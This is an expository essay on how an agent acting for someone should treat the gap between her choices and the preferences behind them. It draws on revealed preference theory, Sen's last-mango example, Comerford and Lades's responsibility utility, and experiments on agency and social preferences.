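# Acting on Someone's Behalf: Following Their Choice or the Preference Behind It

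## Choices, preferences and acting for another person

People often decide things for one another, as parents, doctors and governments do, or as someone does when ordering a meal for a friend who is running late. They need some idea of what the other person wants, and the easiest evidence to find is what she chooses for herself. But this evidence can be misleading, because a person may choose one thing and still prefer that someone else give her another. Economists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers have all had to work out how to act for her when this happens.

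Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, retell an old joke on the subject. A grandmother and a stranger on a train each order cake, and one slice is visibly bigger than the other. The grandmother says she will have the small one. Some weeks later they meet again and are served two unequal slices, and this time the stranger grabs the big one at once. She calls this rude. The stranger asks what she would have done, and she says she would have offered the stranger the big slice. The stranger replies that they would have accepted it, so she has nothing to complain about.

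The reply works only if choosing a slice and wanting it are the same thing. The grandmother would have chosen the small slice, but she may have liked the passenger to offer her the big one, or perhaps only to let her be the one who gave it away. We can't tell which from the joke. Suppose a waiter who has served her for years, and has seen her take the small slice every time, brings each traveller a plate today. He is her agent, meaning that he acts on her behalf, and he has to decide whether to give her the small slice. Her past choices don't settle this by themselves, and neither does a secret liking for cake, because he also has to decide whether he ought to carry out her good manners for her.

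### Preference as choice and preference as judgment

A choice is the option a person picks, or would pick, when the decision is hers. A preference is a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a particular person and compares one thing with another, whereas a person can want something without comparing it to anything else.

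Some economists have tried to define preference without assuming that people rank options in their minds. Earlier economists had explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he kept only the order in which a person ranks things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference through choice, without mentioning mental states. Under this doctrine, called revealed preference, a person's preferences are whatever ranking her choices display. If she takes *x* when she could have had *y*, she prefers *x*, and there is nothing more to find out about her preference between them.

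The definition yields a usable ranking only if her choices are consistent. The usual requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if she takes *x* from a menu (a set of options) that also contains *y*, she must never take *y* and leave *x* when another menu contains both. Bernheim (2008) explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that when her choices meet this condition, an economist can infer the ranking directly from them, with *x* above *y* exactly when she picks *x*, and not *y*, from {*x*, *y*}. By this standard, the grandmother prefers the small slice and the passenger on the train is right.

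Sources disagree about how many economists still believe that a preference is nothing more than the choices people make. Comerford and Lades call it a dominant view that talk of a preference is meaningless unless someone observes the preference in choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not go as far as Samuelson, who may have changed his mind. Part of the confusion arises because "revealed preference" is used in two ways. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe it as the traditional, official way of assessing well-being, in which economists observe what people choose and assume that they are fully rational. Someone can use choices as evidence in this way without believing that a preference is nothing more than those choices.

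The main rival view is that a preference is a judgment about which of two things is better, and that choices depend on beliefs and constraints as well as preferences. The philosopher Hausman (2023) defends a version of this view in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. By "total" he means that a person's ranking of her options reflects everything that influences her choice, including tastes and moral commitments, except her beliefs and what she is able to do. The ranking need not be wise or carefully considered, and parts of it may rest on whim.

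Hausman borrows an example from another philosopher of economics, Guala, to show why inferring people's preferences from their choices requires knowing what they believe. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who saw only where the two men ate would conclude that both prefer Bella Napoli, and would be wrong about Tony.

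Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference, answers that an economist should describe Tony as choosing from the menu he thought he had, which did not include Vesuvio. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent have then made different choices, though nobody could tell by watching them. The economist must know what Tony believes to fill in his menu, and cannot infer beliefs from behaviour without assuming something about what Tony wants. This reply is convincing against anyone who hoped to keep psychology out altogether. It is less damaging to Thoma's more modest claim that economists often do well to treat the causes of choice as a black box.

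Hausman also objects that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, and this objection matters more for anyone acting on another's behalf. In his example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans regain the Senate, though she has no such choice to make. In a two-player game, the player who moves first cares which reply the second player makes but cannot choose it. If preferences are only choices, she has no preferences among the outcomes that depend on that reply. A person can likewise have preferences about what others do for her, but she never chooses what they do. If the waiter sets a slice before the grandmother, she did not pick it, so her past picks can be used to rank it only if one assumes that she feels the same about being served a slice as about picking it.

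A defender can appeal to hypothetical choice and ask what the grandmother *would* pick. Hausman replies that a disposition to choose, given a belief about what is on offer, is already a mental preference. Guala takes neither side. He treats preferences as dispositions that depend on belief and can have quite different underlying causes, and Hausman accepts that a committee or an animal may have preferences in this sense. The cake example raises a further difficulty, because the hypothetical question makes the grandmother the chooser again, and being the chooser may be why she takes the small slice.

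Hausman's account also needs some care before it fits her case. A total ranking includes manners, so she really does rank taking the small slice above taking the big one, and her choice expresses that faithfully. The options have to be described differently. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* makes the general point that nobody has a fixed preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer, described merely as such, because it depends on the circumstances. Who does the choosing can be one of those circumstances. Taking the big slice and being served it are different options, and she can dislike the first and enjoy the second without contradicting herself. The preference behind a choice is the person's ranking of the things others might do for them, setting aside what it would mean to be the one choosing and correcting for mistakes such as Tony's.

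### Where a choice parts from the preference behind it

One reason for the gap is that the act of choosing matters to the person. Bernheim describes a man who must either split a sum of money evenly with a partner or keep all of it. He splits it to avoid guilt. He might still be better off if someone else imposed the unequal division, because he would have all the money without the guilt. Economists and psychologists have found several motives that make a person's ranking of outcomes depend on who does the choosing, an effect called chooser dependence. It is not the only explanation of generous choices. If the man splits the money because he wants his partner to have half, a planner who gives him the whole sum does not make him better off.

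The other reason is error. Tony eats at the wrong pizzeria because he wrongly believes Vesuvio is closed, and he would walk there if someone told him it was open. No fact about the cakes would change the grandmother's pick. Comerford and Lades leave cognitive biases out of their analysis and maintain that a rational, fully informed person can choose something other than what she would most like to receive. A friend can correct Tony's mistake and leave the decision with him. But if the grandmother would like the big slice and will not take it, information won't help her, and someone else has to serve it to her. Not every mistake is as easy to identify as Tony's, and people can also be wrong about what they will want in the future.

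Both of these gaps differ from the gap between what a person chooses and what she goes on to feel, though they are easily confused with it. That gap is relevant to her well-being, which in philosophy means what is ultimately good for the person herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines hedonism as the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For a hedonist, nothing benefits a person unless it makes her life more pleasant or less painful. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Derek Parfit's definition of the desire-satisfaction theory, which holds that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. In the theory's simplest form, a fulfilled desire benefits a person even if she never learns that it was fulfilled.

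Suppose a woman in her eighties pays for an avenue of oaks that will take sixty years to grow, so she will never see them mature. A hedonist will think the purchase does little for her beyond the pleasure of looking forward to the trees, while a desire theorist can count the oaks as good for her. Either way, her choice and her preference agree. If somebody else were spending the money for her, she would still want it to go on oaks. An agent who booked her a cruise instead, thinking she would enjoy it more, would be overriding both her choice and her preference.

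Such cases are common, because people care about more than themselves. Hausman's Abigail, for example, is rightly convinced that control of the Senate will not affect her own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no one can tie preference closely to both choice and welfare, because choices reflect concern for other people, justice and tradition, whereas we expect a person's view of her own welfare to be about herself. So if a choice brings someone little enjoyment, an agent cannot conclude from that alone that she would rather have had something else.

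### Who is acting, and what they can go by

An agent the person has appointed, such as a lawyer or a friend she sends to an auction, has her authority and can usually go back and ask her. But if her answer settles the matter, she is choosing again, and whatever choosing means to her can affect her answer. Comerford and Lades raise this problem for surveys. A respondent who believes her answer could influence what the state provides may feel partly responsible for the result, and may then report what she would choose when asked what she would like to receive.

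A surrogate decides for someone who cannot, for instance a patient with advanced dementia or one under anaesthetic. The patient may have prepared an advance directive, which can contain instructions about treatment or simply name the person who is to decide (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*). Pope (2012) sorts medical surrogates into five types by the source of their authority and lists first those the patient has formally designated, so a surrogate may also be an appointed agent. Unlike other agents, though, a surrogate can ask the patient little or nothing, and has to work from what the patient said and did earlier.

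A planner acts for other people without being asked. In welfare economics the word usually means an official deciding, say, whether to subsidise health care, but a guest who hands someone the last mango without a word is in much the same position. The people affected could often have decided for themselves, and sometimes they do share in the decision. Comerford and Lades point out that in a referendum every voter has some say in the policy she then lives under.

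Any of these agents can follow the person's choice and do what she would have done. Bernheim lists three grounds for deferring to choices: they may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may make for better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. Someone who defers out of respect can bring the grandmother the small slice without claiming that she will be happier with it, but deferring for the sake of her well-being requires a further assumption. Bernheim shows that a planner can safely copy a person's choice if the person gets the same well-being from an outcome whether she or the planner selects it. He adds that this condition rules out the plausible possibility that escaping responsibility makes her better off.

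Another policy is to follow the preference behind the choice, which may mean giving her the big slice. Comerford and Lades recommend this to governments when they impose an outcome on people who had no say in it. Pride and guilt about deciding can shape what people choose, but a passive recipient has decided nothing, so an estimate of her benefit that includes those feelings will be inaccurate. This is a good argument when only the discomfort of choosing kept her from taking the big slice, but it is less clear what it permits when she declined it on principle. The policy also requires evidence that is hard to get, since it is far easier to observe what people take than how they rank the things others might give them.

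The remaining policy is to reconstruct the best available account of what she wants from her choices, statements, values and circumstances. A waiter who remembers that the grandmother never finishes her cake will reach a different conclusion from one who has seen her eyeing the other plate. Medicine and law rely heavily on reconstruction. Under the standard of substituted judgment, which the law prefers for patients who were once able to decide, the surrogate works out what the patient would have wanted.

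Even then, the agent has to know whether he is reconstructing a decision or a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the surrogate's task both as finding what the patient would have wanted and as finding the decision he would have made. These usually lead to the same action. But suppose a father would always have told his children not to give up work to nurse him, yet would have been delighted if one of them had insisted. A surrogate who reconstructs his decision looks for a nursing home, while one who reconstructs the preference behind it asks the father's daughter whether she is willing to take him in.

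## Why people choose what they would rather not be given

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described cases much like the grandmother's cake. A guest arrives at a garden party and sees which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if a bossy host ordered her to sit in it, but if the host lets her choose, she takes a worse one. In Sen's other example, she prefers mangoes to apples and will not take the last mango from a fruit basket, but she is very pleased if somebody forces it on her.

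Sen did not think the guest was confused. An economist can still describe her as choosing what she ranks highest, provided her ranking covers how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. Sen calls the final distribution of chairs or fruit the "culmination outcome". The "comprehensive outcome" also includes the process, especially who did the choosing. The guest may like being given the last mango best, taking an apple less, and taking the last mango least.

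### The mango and the weak axiom

Suppose the basket holds one mango, *m*₁, and two apples, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Call this menu *S*. The host then adds a second mango, *m*₂, which makes a larger menu *T* = {*m*₁, *m*₂, *a*₁, *a*₂}. With two mangoes on offer the guest happily takes one, because she leaves another for somebody else. Her ranking of the same mango and the same apple now depends on the circumstances:

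| Who picks | Menu | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | *S*: one mango, two apples | *m*₁ above *a*₁ |
| She does | *S*: one mango, two apples | *a*₁ above *m*₁ |
| She does | *T*: two mangoes, two apples | *m*₁ above *a*₁ |

Only the chooser changes between the top and middle rows, so this is a case of chooser dependence. She chooses in both the middle and bottom rows, and only the menu changes. Sen calls this menu dependence, meaning that a person's ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer.

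Her menu-dependent choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. From *S* she takes *a*₁ when she could have had *m*₁. Under the axiom, she cannot then take *m*₁ and leave *a*₁ from any other menu that contains both, but she does so from *T*. An economist who infers her preferences from her picks has to conclude that she prefers the apple to the mango and the mango to the apple. The same contradiction arises if she takes *m*₂ from the larger basket, since the host can repeat the comparison with a basket in which *m*₂ is the only mango, and she will leave it there.

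Chooser dependence alone would not have caused this trouble, because the axiom compares one of her picks with another, and in the top row of the table she picks nothing. An economist who saw her choose only from baskets with a single mango would find her consistent and conclude that she likes apples better.

A breach of the axiom also does not prove that she would like someone to give her the mango. She might leave a lone mango because she suspects that other guests have squeezed it and put it back, but take one from a fuller basket because she does not suspect this there. Her choices would be the same as before, but she would not want anyone to give her the lone mango.

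Defenders of the axiom can reply that "the last mango" and "a mango with another left in the basket" are different options, just as taking the big slice of cake and being served it are. She prefers an apple to the last mango, but prefers a mango to an apple when another mango is left. People often describe goods this way. Comerford and Lades observe that a coat made under fair-trade principles counts as a different good from an otherwise identical coat made in a sweatshop, and they treat an outcome imposed by a dictator as different from the same outcome caused by nature.

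Sen answers that this kind of redescription makes the axiom impossible to violate. The weak axiom restricts her choices only when the same options appear on more than one menu. If an economist may write the menu into the description of every option, so that each mango becomes "a mango from this particular basket", no option ever appears twice, and even a guest who picked fruit at random would satisfy the axiom.

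A defender can avoid this result by counting only the differences that matter to the person. The guest cares whether the mango is the last one but not whether the basket is wicker. The restriction is sensible, but the economist needs to know about her manners before he can apply it, just as he needed to know what Tony believed about the pizzeria. Redescription therefore helps us understand the guest, but it does little to defend the doctrine that her choices are all there is to understand.

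### Four reasons for leaving the mango

Sen gives four possible explanations for why a guest takes an apple and leaves the mango: her reputation, a moral commitment, direct effects on her well-being, and convention. More than one may be true of the same guest. Whether a friend should hand her the mango depends on why she leaves it.

A guest may leave the mango because she expects to benefit from a reputation for being considerate and to suffer from one for grabbing chairs. She would take it if nobody could find out. Comerford and Lades cite an experiment by Samek and Sheremeta in which people were less inclined to donate to charity when their donations were confidential, which suggests that some generosity depends on being seen. A friend can hand her the mango without misgivings, since she gets the fruit and nobody thinks worse of her. But he should wait until others have seen her leave it.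 If he puts it on her plate before she reaches the basket, she loses the chance to be seen declining it, which she valued.

The act of choosing may also be unpleasant. Sen's guest might dislike the looks she gets as she heads for the good chair, even if everyone will have forgotten by the next day. Private feelings can have the same effect. Comerford and Lades describe a study by van de Ven and Zeelenberg, who gave people a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for another ticket and a pen. The new ticket was just as likely to win, so the pen was pure gain, yet more than a third of the participants refused. Participants were less willing to swap if they could see the number on their original ticket than if it was sealed in an envelope, which prevented them from ever learning that they had given away the winner. Comerford and Lades attribute the refusals to fear of regret. If a friend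 made the exchange for such a person, she would get the pen without having made a decision she could regret.

A guest who dislikes reaching for the last mango benefits when a friend hands it to her. The friend has to be right about what she dislikes, though. Some people hate to be seen eating the last of anything, and pressing the mango on such a guest in front of the whole party exposes her to the looks she was trying to avoid.

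If she leaves the mango because she thinks taking it would be wrong, he needs to know why she thinks so. She may believe that nobody should help herself to the last piece, in which case she can accept it from him without breaking that rule. Or she may think the mango ought to go to a child who has had no fruit. If he then gives it to her, he causes what she was trying to prevent, and her love of mangoes doesn't excuse him. Sen regards moral commitment as a motive that can lead people to act against their own interests, so the fact that she would enjoy the mango doesn't show that she would want it.

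Finally, Sen allows that the guest may simply follow the established rule of proper behaviour, without thinking about her reputation, comfort or ethics. He shows that one can represent such a rule as a constraint she places on herself. She first excludes the options she may not take, then picks the best of the rest. When the basket holds only one mango, the rule excludes it and she chooses between two apples, but when there are two mangoes, she is free to take one. She prefers mangoes to apples in both cases, so her choice from the smaller basket shows only that she follows the rule.

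To treat this guest well, a friend has to know the local rules, including the rules for receiving. Where manners require a guest to refuse at first, he should give her first refusal as little weight as her choice of the apple. The importance of personal preference in everyday choices may also vary. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) suggests that choosing by personal preference may matter less to the experience of agency, the sense of being the author of one's acts, for Indians than for North Americans. The paper still describes choice as widely practised and valued in South Asia. It uses "Indian" and "North American" for people taking part in particular practices and social settings, and the same person can take part in both. If the paper is right, the apple is weaker evidence of what a guest likes in some settings than in others.

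A friend can sometimes tell these explanations apart by what the guest does when she finds the basket alone, knowing that others will come to it later. She will take the last mango if she cares only about her reputation, but leave it if she thinks it belongs to the child. Offering her the mango is less informative, because accepting or refusing it makes her the chooser again.

### Choiceless utility and responsibility utility

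Comerford and Lades put all this into a formula. They begin with choiceless utility, a term that they take from the economists Loomes and Sugden. It is the value an outcome has for a person when she experiences it without having chosen it, perhaps because natural forces or a dictatorial government imposed it on her. They add responsibility utility, the value or cost to her of being the one responsible:

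value when she chooses = choiceless utility + responsibility utility

responsibility utility = how good responsibility feels × how responsible she feels

Responsibility utility is the product of the two factors, so it is zero if either of them is zero. A woman who picks an orange over an apple is fully responsible for the choice, but she is unlikely to feel proud or ashamed of it. A woman who learns that it rained on her rival's wedding may be pleased, but she had no part in it. When being responsible for an outcome makes a person feel guilty or embarrassed, responsibility utility is negative.

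Comerford and Lades use "desirance" for a ranking by choiceless utility alone and "preference" for the ranking that includes both parts. They coined "desirance" because economics had no term for how people rank outcomes they do not choose. Someone who would rather it rained tomorrow has a desirance for rain, since she cannot choose the weather. For a person who makes no mistakes, a desirance is much the same as the preference behind a choice.

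This example uses the values they chose to illustrate the theory. A woman orders a year's supply of frozen dinners, made up of *x* vegetable stews and *y* pizzas, and she feels a little proud whenever she chooses a stew. Her choiceless utility is *x*^0.4 × *y*^0.6, a standard form in which more of either dinner is always better but each extra one adds less than the one before. Her responsibility utility is 0.5*x*, or half a point for each stew she chooses.

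Bundle A has 100 of each dinner, so its choiceless utility is 100^0.4 × 100^0.6 = 100. Bundle B has 200 stews and 50 pizzas, so its choiceless utility is 200^0.4 × 50^0.6 ≈ 87.

| Bundle | Stews (*x*) | Pizzas (*y*) | Value if someone gives it to her | Responsibility utility | Value if she chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| B | 200 | 50 | about 87 | 100 | about 187 |

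When she does the ordering, she picks B because it gives her 187 points and A gives her 150. If her brother fills the freezer while she is away, she is better off with A. A brother who copies last year's order will think he has respected her tastes, but he will leave her 13 points worse off than if he had chosen A. This can happen even if her pride is slight, because B scores higher than A when she orders as long as each stew brings her more than about 0.13 points of pride.

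However, the bundle she chooses for herself has the highest number in the table. If only her score matters, her brother should let her place the order. He has reason to give her A only if she cannot choose, or if choosing would take time or effort that the formula leaves out.

The advice changes when responsibility feels bad, as it does with the last mango. Suppose she has 100 apples, and a neighbour invites her to pick as many mangoes as she likes from his tree. Her choiceless utility has the same form as before, with mangoes as *x* and apples as *y*, but embarrassment now takes away half a point for each mango she picks. She will stop at about 69 mangoes, because beyond that another one adds less than half a point to her enjoyment. Any more that the neighbour left on her doorstep would still make her better off. Even the 69 she picked are worth only about 52 to her, against 86 if he had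 brought them round, so he should do the picking. Comerford and Lades say that in such cases a good eventually becomes a bad for the person who has to choose it, although she would still enjoy having more.

They find a similar conflict in a study of biased advice by Sah and colleagues. An adviser with a stake in the decision recommended the worse of two options. The people he advised said the other option was more attractive, yet most took the one he recommended. They felt uncomfortable about turning him down and wanted to help him. If someone else had decided for them, they could have had the better option without an awkward refusal.

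### What people chose and what satisfied them

Experiments on this subject usually involve money that goes to someone else, so that researchers can keep the participant's own payment fixed and vary only who decides. Psychologists say a participant with some influence over the outcome has "agency", though she is not acting on anyone's behalf.

Some studies of fairness had found that people dislike inequality, and others that people want to increase the total that everyone receives. In *Agency and the Construction of Social Preference*, Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv (2011) suspected that the difference depended on whether participants could affect the payments or only judge them. In three studies, they paid people for a task and asked them to consider the salary of another participant who did the same work. Some participants set this salary themselves. Others said how satisfied they would be with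 equivalent salaries that were already fixed. Those who set the salaries were less concerned about earning less than the other person, and were even willing to sacrifice some of their own pay to increase the other's.

The other group's answers suggest that many of the salary-setters would resent a boss who paid their colleagues more than them, though someone who saw only their choices might conclude that they would welcome it. Comerford and Lades point out a weakness in this comparison. One group chose and the other rated its satisfaction, so the groups differed in the kind of question they answered as well as in their power to decide. People might sound more generous when choosing than when rating even if responsibility had no effect.

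Comerford and Lades therefore ran an experiment in which everyone answered a question about satisfaction. They recruited 332 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 203 who passed a check that they were reading the instructions. Of these, 103 served only as possible recipients of a bonus, leaving 100 whose answers counted. Each of these 100 earned $0.35 and learned that another participant would receive either $0.35 or $0.50.

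For 51 of them, a random process would set the other person's payment, and they said which amount would satisfy them more. The other 49 read that they would choose the payment on a later screen, and said which amount would satisfy them more if it came about "because of your choice". Among those who were going to choose, 73% said the larger payment would satisfy them more, compared with 53% of those who were not. If choosing made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100.

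The choosers then made real decisions, and 46 of the 49 picked the payment they had said would satisfy them more, which suggests that they meant their answers. The non-choosers' answers could not affect the payment. If they had, the non-choosers too would have had a reason to feel responsible for it.

The shift was modest. Just over half of the people with no say still preferred the other participant to earn more than they did, so much of the choosers' generosity probably did not depend on choosing. Nobody answered in both roles, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of any individual changing her mind. But unless the two groups differed by chance, at least a fifth of people would rank the payments differently as choosers than as bystanders. An agent who gives other people more on such a person's behalf, because she would have done so herself, leaves her less satisfied than equal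 pay would have.

Comerford and Lades tested whether responsibility utility explains these differences. They asked each participant how responsible she felt for the payment, and how good or bad she would feel about herself for paying each of the two amounts. They then multiplied her responsibility rating (0 to 4) by the difference between her two ratings of how she would feel about herself (−4 to 4). The average product was 3.45 for choosers and 0.98 for non-choosers. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the effect of being a chooser was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that responsibility utility "fully explains" the difference.

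That conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect of being a chooser fell from about 20 percentage points to 14, so roughly two-thirds of it remained. With only 100 participants, the result is consistent with both no remaining effect and one larger than the original. Comerford and Lades also acknowledge that participants answered the questions about responsibility just after saying which payment they preferred. Some may have adjusted their later answers to fit, which would make responsibility utility look more important than it is.

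The non-choosers also felt more responsible than expected. They had just read that a random process would set the payment, so Comerford and Lades expected them to feel almost no responsibility for it, but they averaged 2.22, against 3.18 for the choosers. Some may have engaged in magical thinking, and others may have answered carelessly. If they really did feel responsible, the experiment compared more responsibility with less rather than with none, and the difference between choosing and merely receiving could be larger than 20 points.

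Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv (2012), in *Social preferences shaped by conflicting motives*, tested other explanations in five studies with imaginary scenarios. In the simplest, 32 students imagined winning a scholarship of 1,000 Israeli shekels, while another student would receive either 1,000 or 2,000 from a later programme. Some imagined having told this student about the programme, and the rest imagined having only asked about the amount. They rated which outcome would satisfy them more, from 1 (the other student getting the same) to 6 (the other student getting double). Those who had told the student about the programme averaged 4.33, and those who had only asked averaged 3.00.

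Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv tested whether the helpful students expected a favour in return. They asked 100 students to imagine having bought a camera for 1,500 shekels. In one version of the story, the student had recommended the shop to someone who then bought the same camera there; in the other, the student had merely heard about that person's purchase. Students who had recommended the shop were more pleased to imagine that the other buyer had paid only 1,200 shekels, averaging 3.80 against 2.39 for those who had not. It made almost no difference whether the buyer was a colleague or a stranger on an internet forum. Sen's first explanation cannot account for this result on its own, because a stranger is unlikely to return the favour and his opinion will hardly affect a student's reputation among people she knows.

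Perhaps the students who recommended the shop wanted to feel that they had given good advice. In the next study, some of the 99 participants imagined that the stranger had gone to a different shop by mistake, so their advice had not affected what he paid. They were about as pleased by the lower price (3.23) as participants whose advice he had followed (3.27), and more pleased than those who had given no advice (2.42).

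The remaining two studies used votes. Students imagined that they had won 10,000 shekels and that their town was deciding whether later winners should get 10,000 or 15,000. In one study of 61 students, 25% of those without a vote said they would be more satisfied with the larger amount, compared with 62% of those who imagined having already voted confidentially, without being told which way. In the final study, which had 160 participants, Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv varied how much the vote counted. Among students with no vote, 58% favored the larger award. That share was 70% among those with one vote among many, and 83% both among those with one vote among a few and among those with the only vote.

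The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In the last two studies, students without a vote answered the same question about the same scholarship, yet 25% favoured the larger award in one and 58% in the other. That 33-point gap is nearly as large as the effect of having a vote in the first of those studies. The final study also repeats the flaw of the 2011 experiments, because students with a vote said how they would vote while the others said what would satisfy them. The effect is not confined to students, however. *Group size and agency level as predictors of social preference in organizations*, which also used imaginary scenarios, found that among 240 employees and managers of an Israeli company, groups with more influence over the outcome leaned towards generosity.

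### Do the two parts simply add?

In Comerford and Lades's formula, choosing an outcome adds responsibility utility to its value and leaves the rest, its choiceless utility, unchanged. They assume this without testing it, on the grounds that choiceless utility by definition does not depend on a person's role, while responsibility utility depends only on that role.

Responsibility utility can be defined as the value of an outcome when a person chooses it minus its value when someone gives it to her. But this definition doesn't explain her choice, because it holds whatever people do, just as the weak axiom rules out nothing if options can be redescribed without limit. The formula makes an empirical claim only if responsibility utility is measured separately, for example as pride multiplied by the feeling of responsibility. The experiment that used this measure left most of the estimated difference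 unexplained and was too small to show whether other factors contributed.

The last mango is a more definite problem for Comerford and Lades's formula, which lets responsibility utility depend on what a person chooses but not on what else was available. Suppose that a mango is worth 10 to the guest when someone gives it to her, an apple is worth 7, and she feels nothing about choosing an apple. She leaves the last mango only if responsibility for taking a mango reduces her utility by more than 3, and she takes one of two mangoes only if it reduces her utility by less than 3. The reduction must be the same in the formula, because taking a mango is the same choice in both cases. The formula can therefore explain why she leaves the last mango, but not also why she takes one of two.

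The formula is easy to repair. If the penalty is 5 when the mango is the last one and 0 otherwise, the guest behaves as Sen describes, and the two parts still add. But anyone who uses this version has to work out the penalty separately for every menu, from some account of why the guest minds. Sen's self-imposed constraint gives the same picks without assigning a number to her embarrassment. It fits a guest who follows a rule automatically better than one who would take the last mango if she were hungry enough, because no amount of hunger can outweigh a strict rule.

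Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv offer a theory that conflicts more deeply with simple addition, because in it choosing changes how the outcome itself feels, besides whatever pride it brings. They propose that a person who learns that a colleague earns more than she does is hurt because she takes it as a sign of her own low standing. If she set the salaries herself, the difference hurts less because it reflects her own decision and not her standing. They also propose that she cares more about the colleague's welfare when she has helped determine it.

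Some later findings fit this theory. Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2018), in *Disadvantaged but not dissatisfied*, found that a sense of agency made workers less dissatisfied when others did better. Children often protest at getting less than another child, but will sometimes give the other child more when they are in charge. *You Cannot Give her More Than me, but I can* considers whether such children are content with less or only want to avoid looking envious. Gordon-Hecker, Shaw and Choshen-Hillel (2022), in *One For Me, Two For You*, report that agency increases children's satisfaction with getting less. Greater satisfaction does not decide between the theories, however. A child may be happier because the inequality bothers her less, or because she is proud of having been kind even though it bothers her just as much.

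*How agency shapes social preferences* reports two studies with 586 participants, who compared an equal split, such as 50 cents each, with one that gave them 50 cents and another participant 70. Some made a choice that the researchers carried out, while others stated a preference knowing that the laboratory manager had already decided. The researchers measured conflict by tracking the computer mouse and timing the answers, since people who are torn between two options tend to hesitate and waver. They predicted that people with the power to decide would feel less conflict than the others when picking the generous split, and more when picking the equal one. In both studies, conflict depended on the combination of whether people had that power and which split they picked. The paper concludes that agency changes people's preferences while they are making the decision.

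The result counts against the idea that choosers want equality as much as everyone else and force themselves to be generous. It is less of a problem for addition. If pride adds enough value to the generous split, a chooser will clearly prefer it and move towards it without much hesitation, even if the inequality bothers her as much as before.

Two results also cast some doubt on whether feelings of responsibility should enter the formula as a multiplier. The students in the camera story were just as pleased for a stranger who had gone to the wrong shop, although their advice had not affected his price. In the final voting study, people with the only vote were no more generous than people with one of a few. Neither result is conclusive. People may feel responsible for things they did not cause, as the participants in Comerford and Lades's experiment did when a random process set the payment.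 In the voting study, 83% of students were already voting for the larger award, which may have left little room for an increase.

An experiment could test whether the two effects simply add by varying both whether the participant decides the other person's pay and whether she learns that it is higher than her own. If the effects add, deciding should raise her satisfaction by the same amount whether or not she learns of the difference. If Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv are right, deciding should raise her satisfaction more when she does learn of it, because having decided makes the difference bother her less.

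Subtracting a person's pride in a choice from the value she places on it may not show whether she would like to be given the same thing, because choosing it herself can also make its drawbacks bother her less. Suppose a woman values a colleague's pay rise at 4 for his sake, but falling behind him takes away 6 if their employer decides on the rise. The rise is then worth −2 to her. If she makes the decision herself, falling behind takes away only 1 and pride adds 3, so the rise is worth 6. An employer who knew that total and how much of it was pride would subtract 3 from 6 and conclude that she would be pleased if he granted the rise. He would be wrong, because his subtraction leaves out the extra 5 that falling behind takes away when he decides.

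## Why choices alone cannot show what a person wants done for her

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that the employer cannot learn from the woman's choices alone which situations are better for her, even if she never makes a mistake. This holds however many choices he observes, including how she sets other people's pay and whether she volunteers for such decisions or avoids them.

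In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) illustrate the argument with a woman called Norma, adapted from an example of Kőszegi and Rabin's. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. Like the man who split a sum with his partner to avoid guilt, she hates to be responsible for an unfair division, so she shares equally, however the task is presented. But she is selfish, and very much wishes that someone else would make the decision and give her all the money. Her choices can therefore mislead whoever chooses for her, which Bernheim and colleagues call the non-comparability problem.

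### Two people who make the same choices

Suppose the sum is $10, and Norma can either split it evenly or keep it all. Call this menu *X*, and write U(*X*, *x*) for the value to her of taking option *x* from it. If someone else has already decided, her menu has only one option.

An economist watches her choose from many menus and finds a function U that fits, meaning that on every menu the option she takes has the highest value. He then adds W(*X*), a number that can differ between menus but is the same for every option on any one of them. If *c* is the option she takes and *x* is any other option on the menu, then

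U(*X*, *c*) ≥ U(*X*, *x*) implies U(*X*, *c*) + W(*X*) ≥ U(*X*, *x*) + W(*X*).

So the new function predicts exactly the same choices. It may rank the menus themselves quite differently, though, because W can add 100 points to one menu and take 100 from another. Here W takes 9 points from one menu and leaves the others alone:

| What happens | Selfish Norma (U) | W | Generous Norma (U + W) |
|---|---|---|---|
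| She can choose, and splits evenly | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| She can choose, and keeps everything | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Someone else splits it evenly | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | −9 | 1 |

Both women split the money whenever they can, because splitting it is worth 5 to them and keeping it all is worth 2. The selfish one shares to avoid guilt, and would most like someone else to hand her the whole $10. The generous one dislikes having more than her friend, and minds it slightly more when she can't correct it, so being handed the whole $10 is the worst outcome in the table for her. Someone dividing the money on Norma's behalf needs to know which of the two women she is, but he can't learn this from her choices, because both women would make the same ones.

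Checking Norma's choices for consistency doesn't help either. The guest who left the last mango took one from a fuller basket, and this violation of the weak axiom showed that her choices didn't simply follow her preference. Norma takes the even split whenever it is available, so her choices satisfy the axiom.

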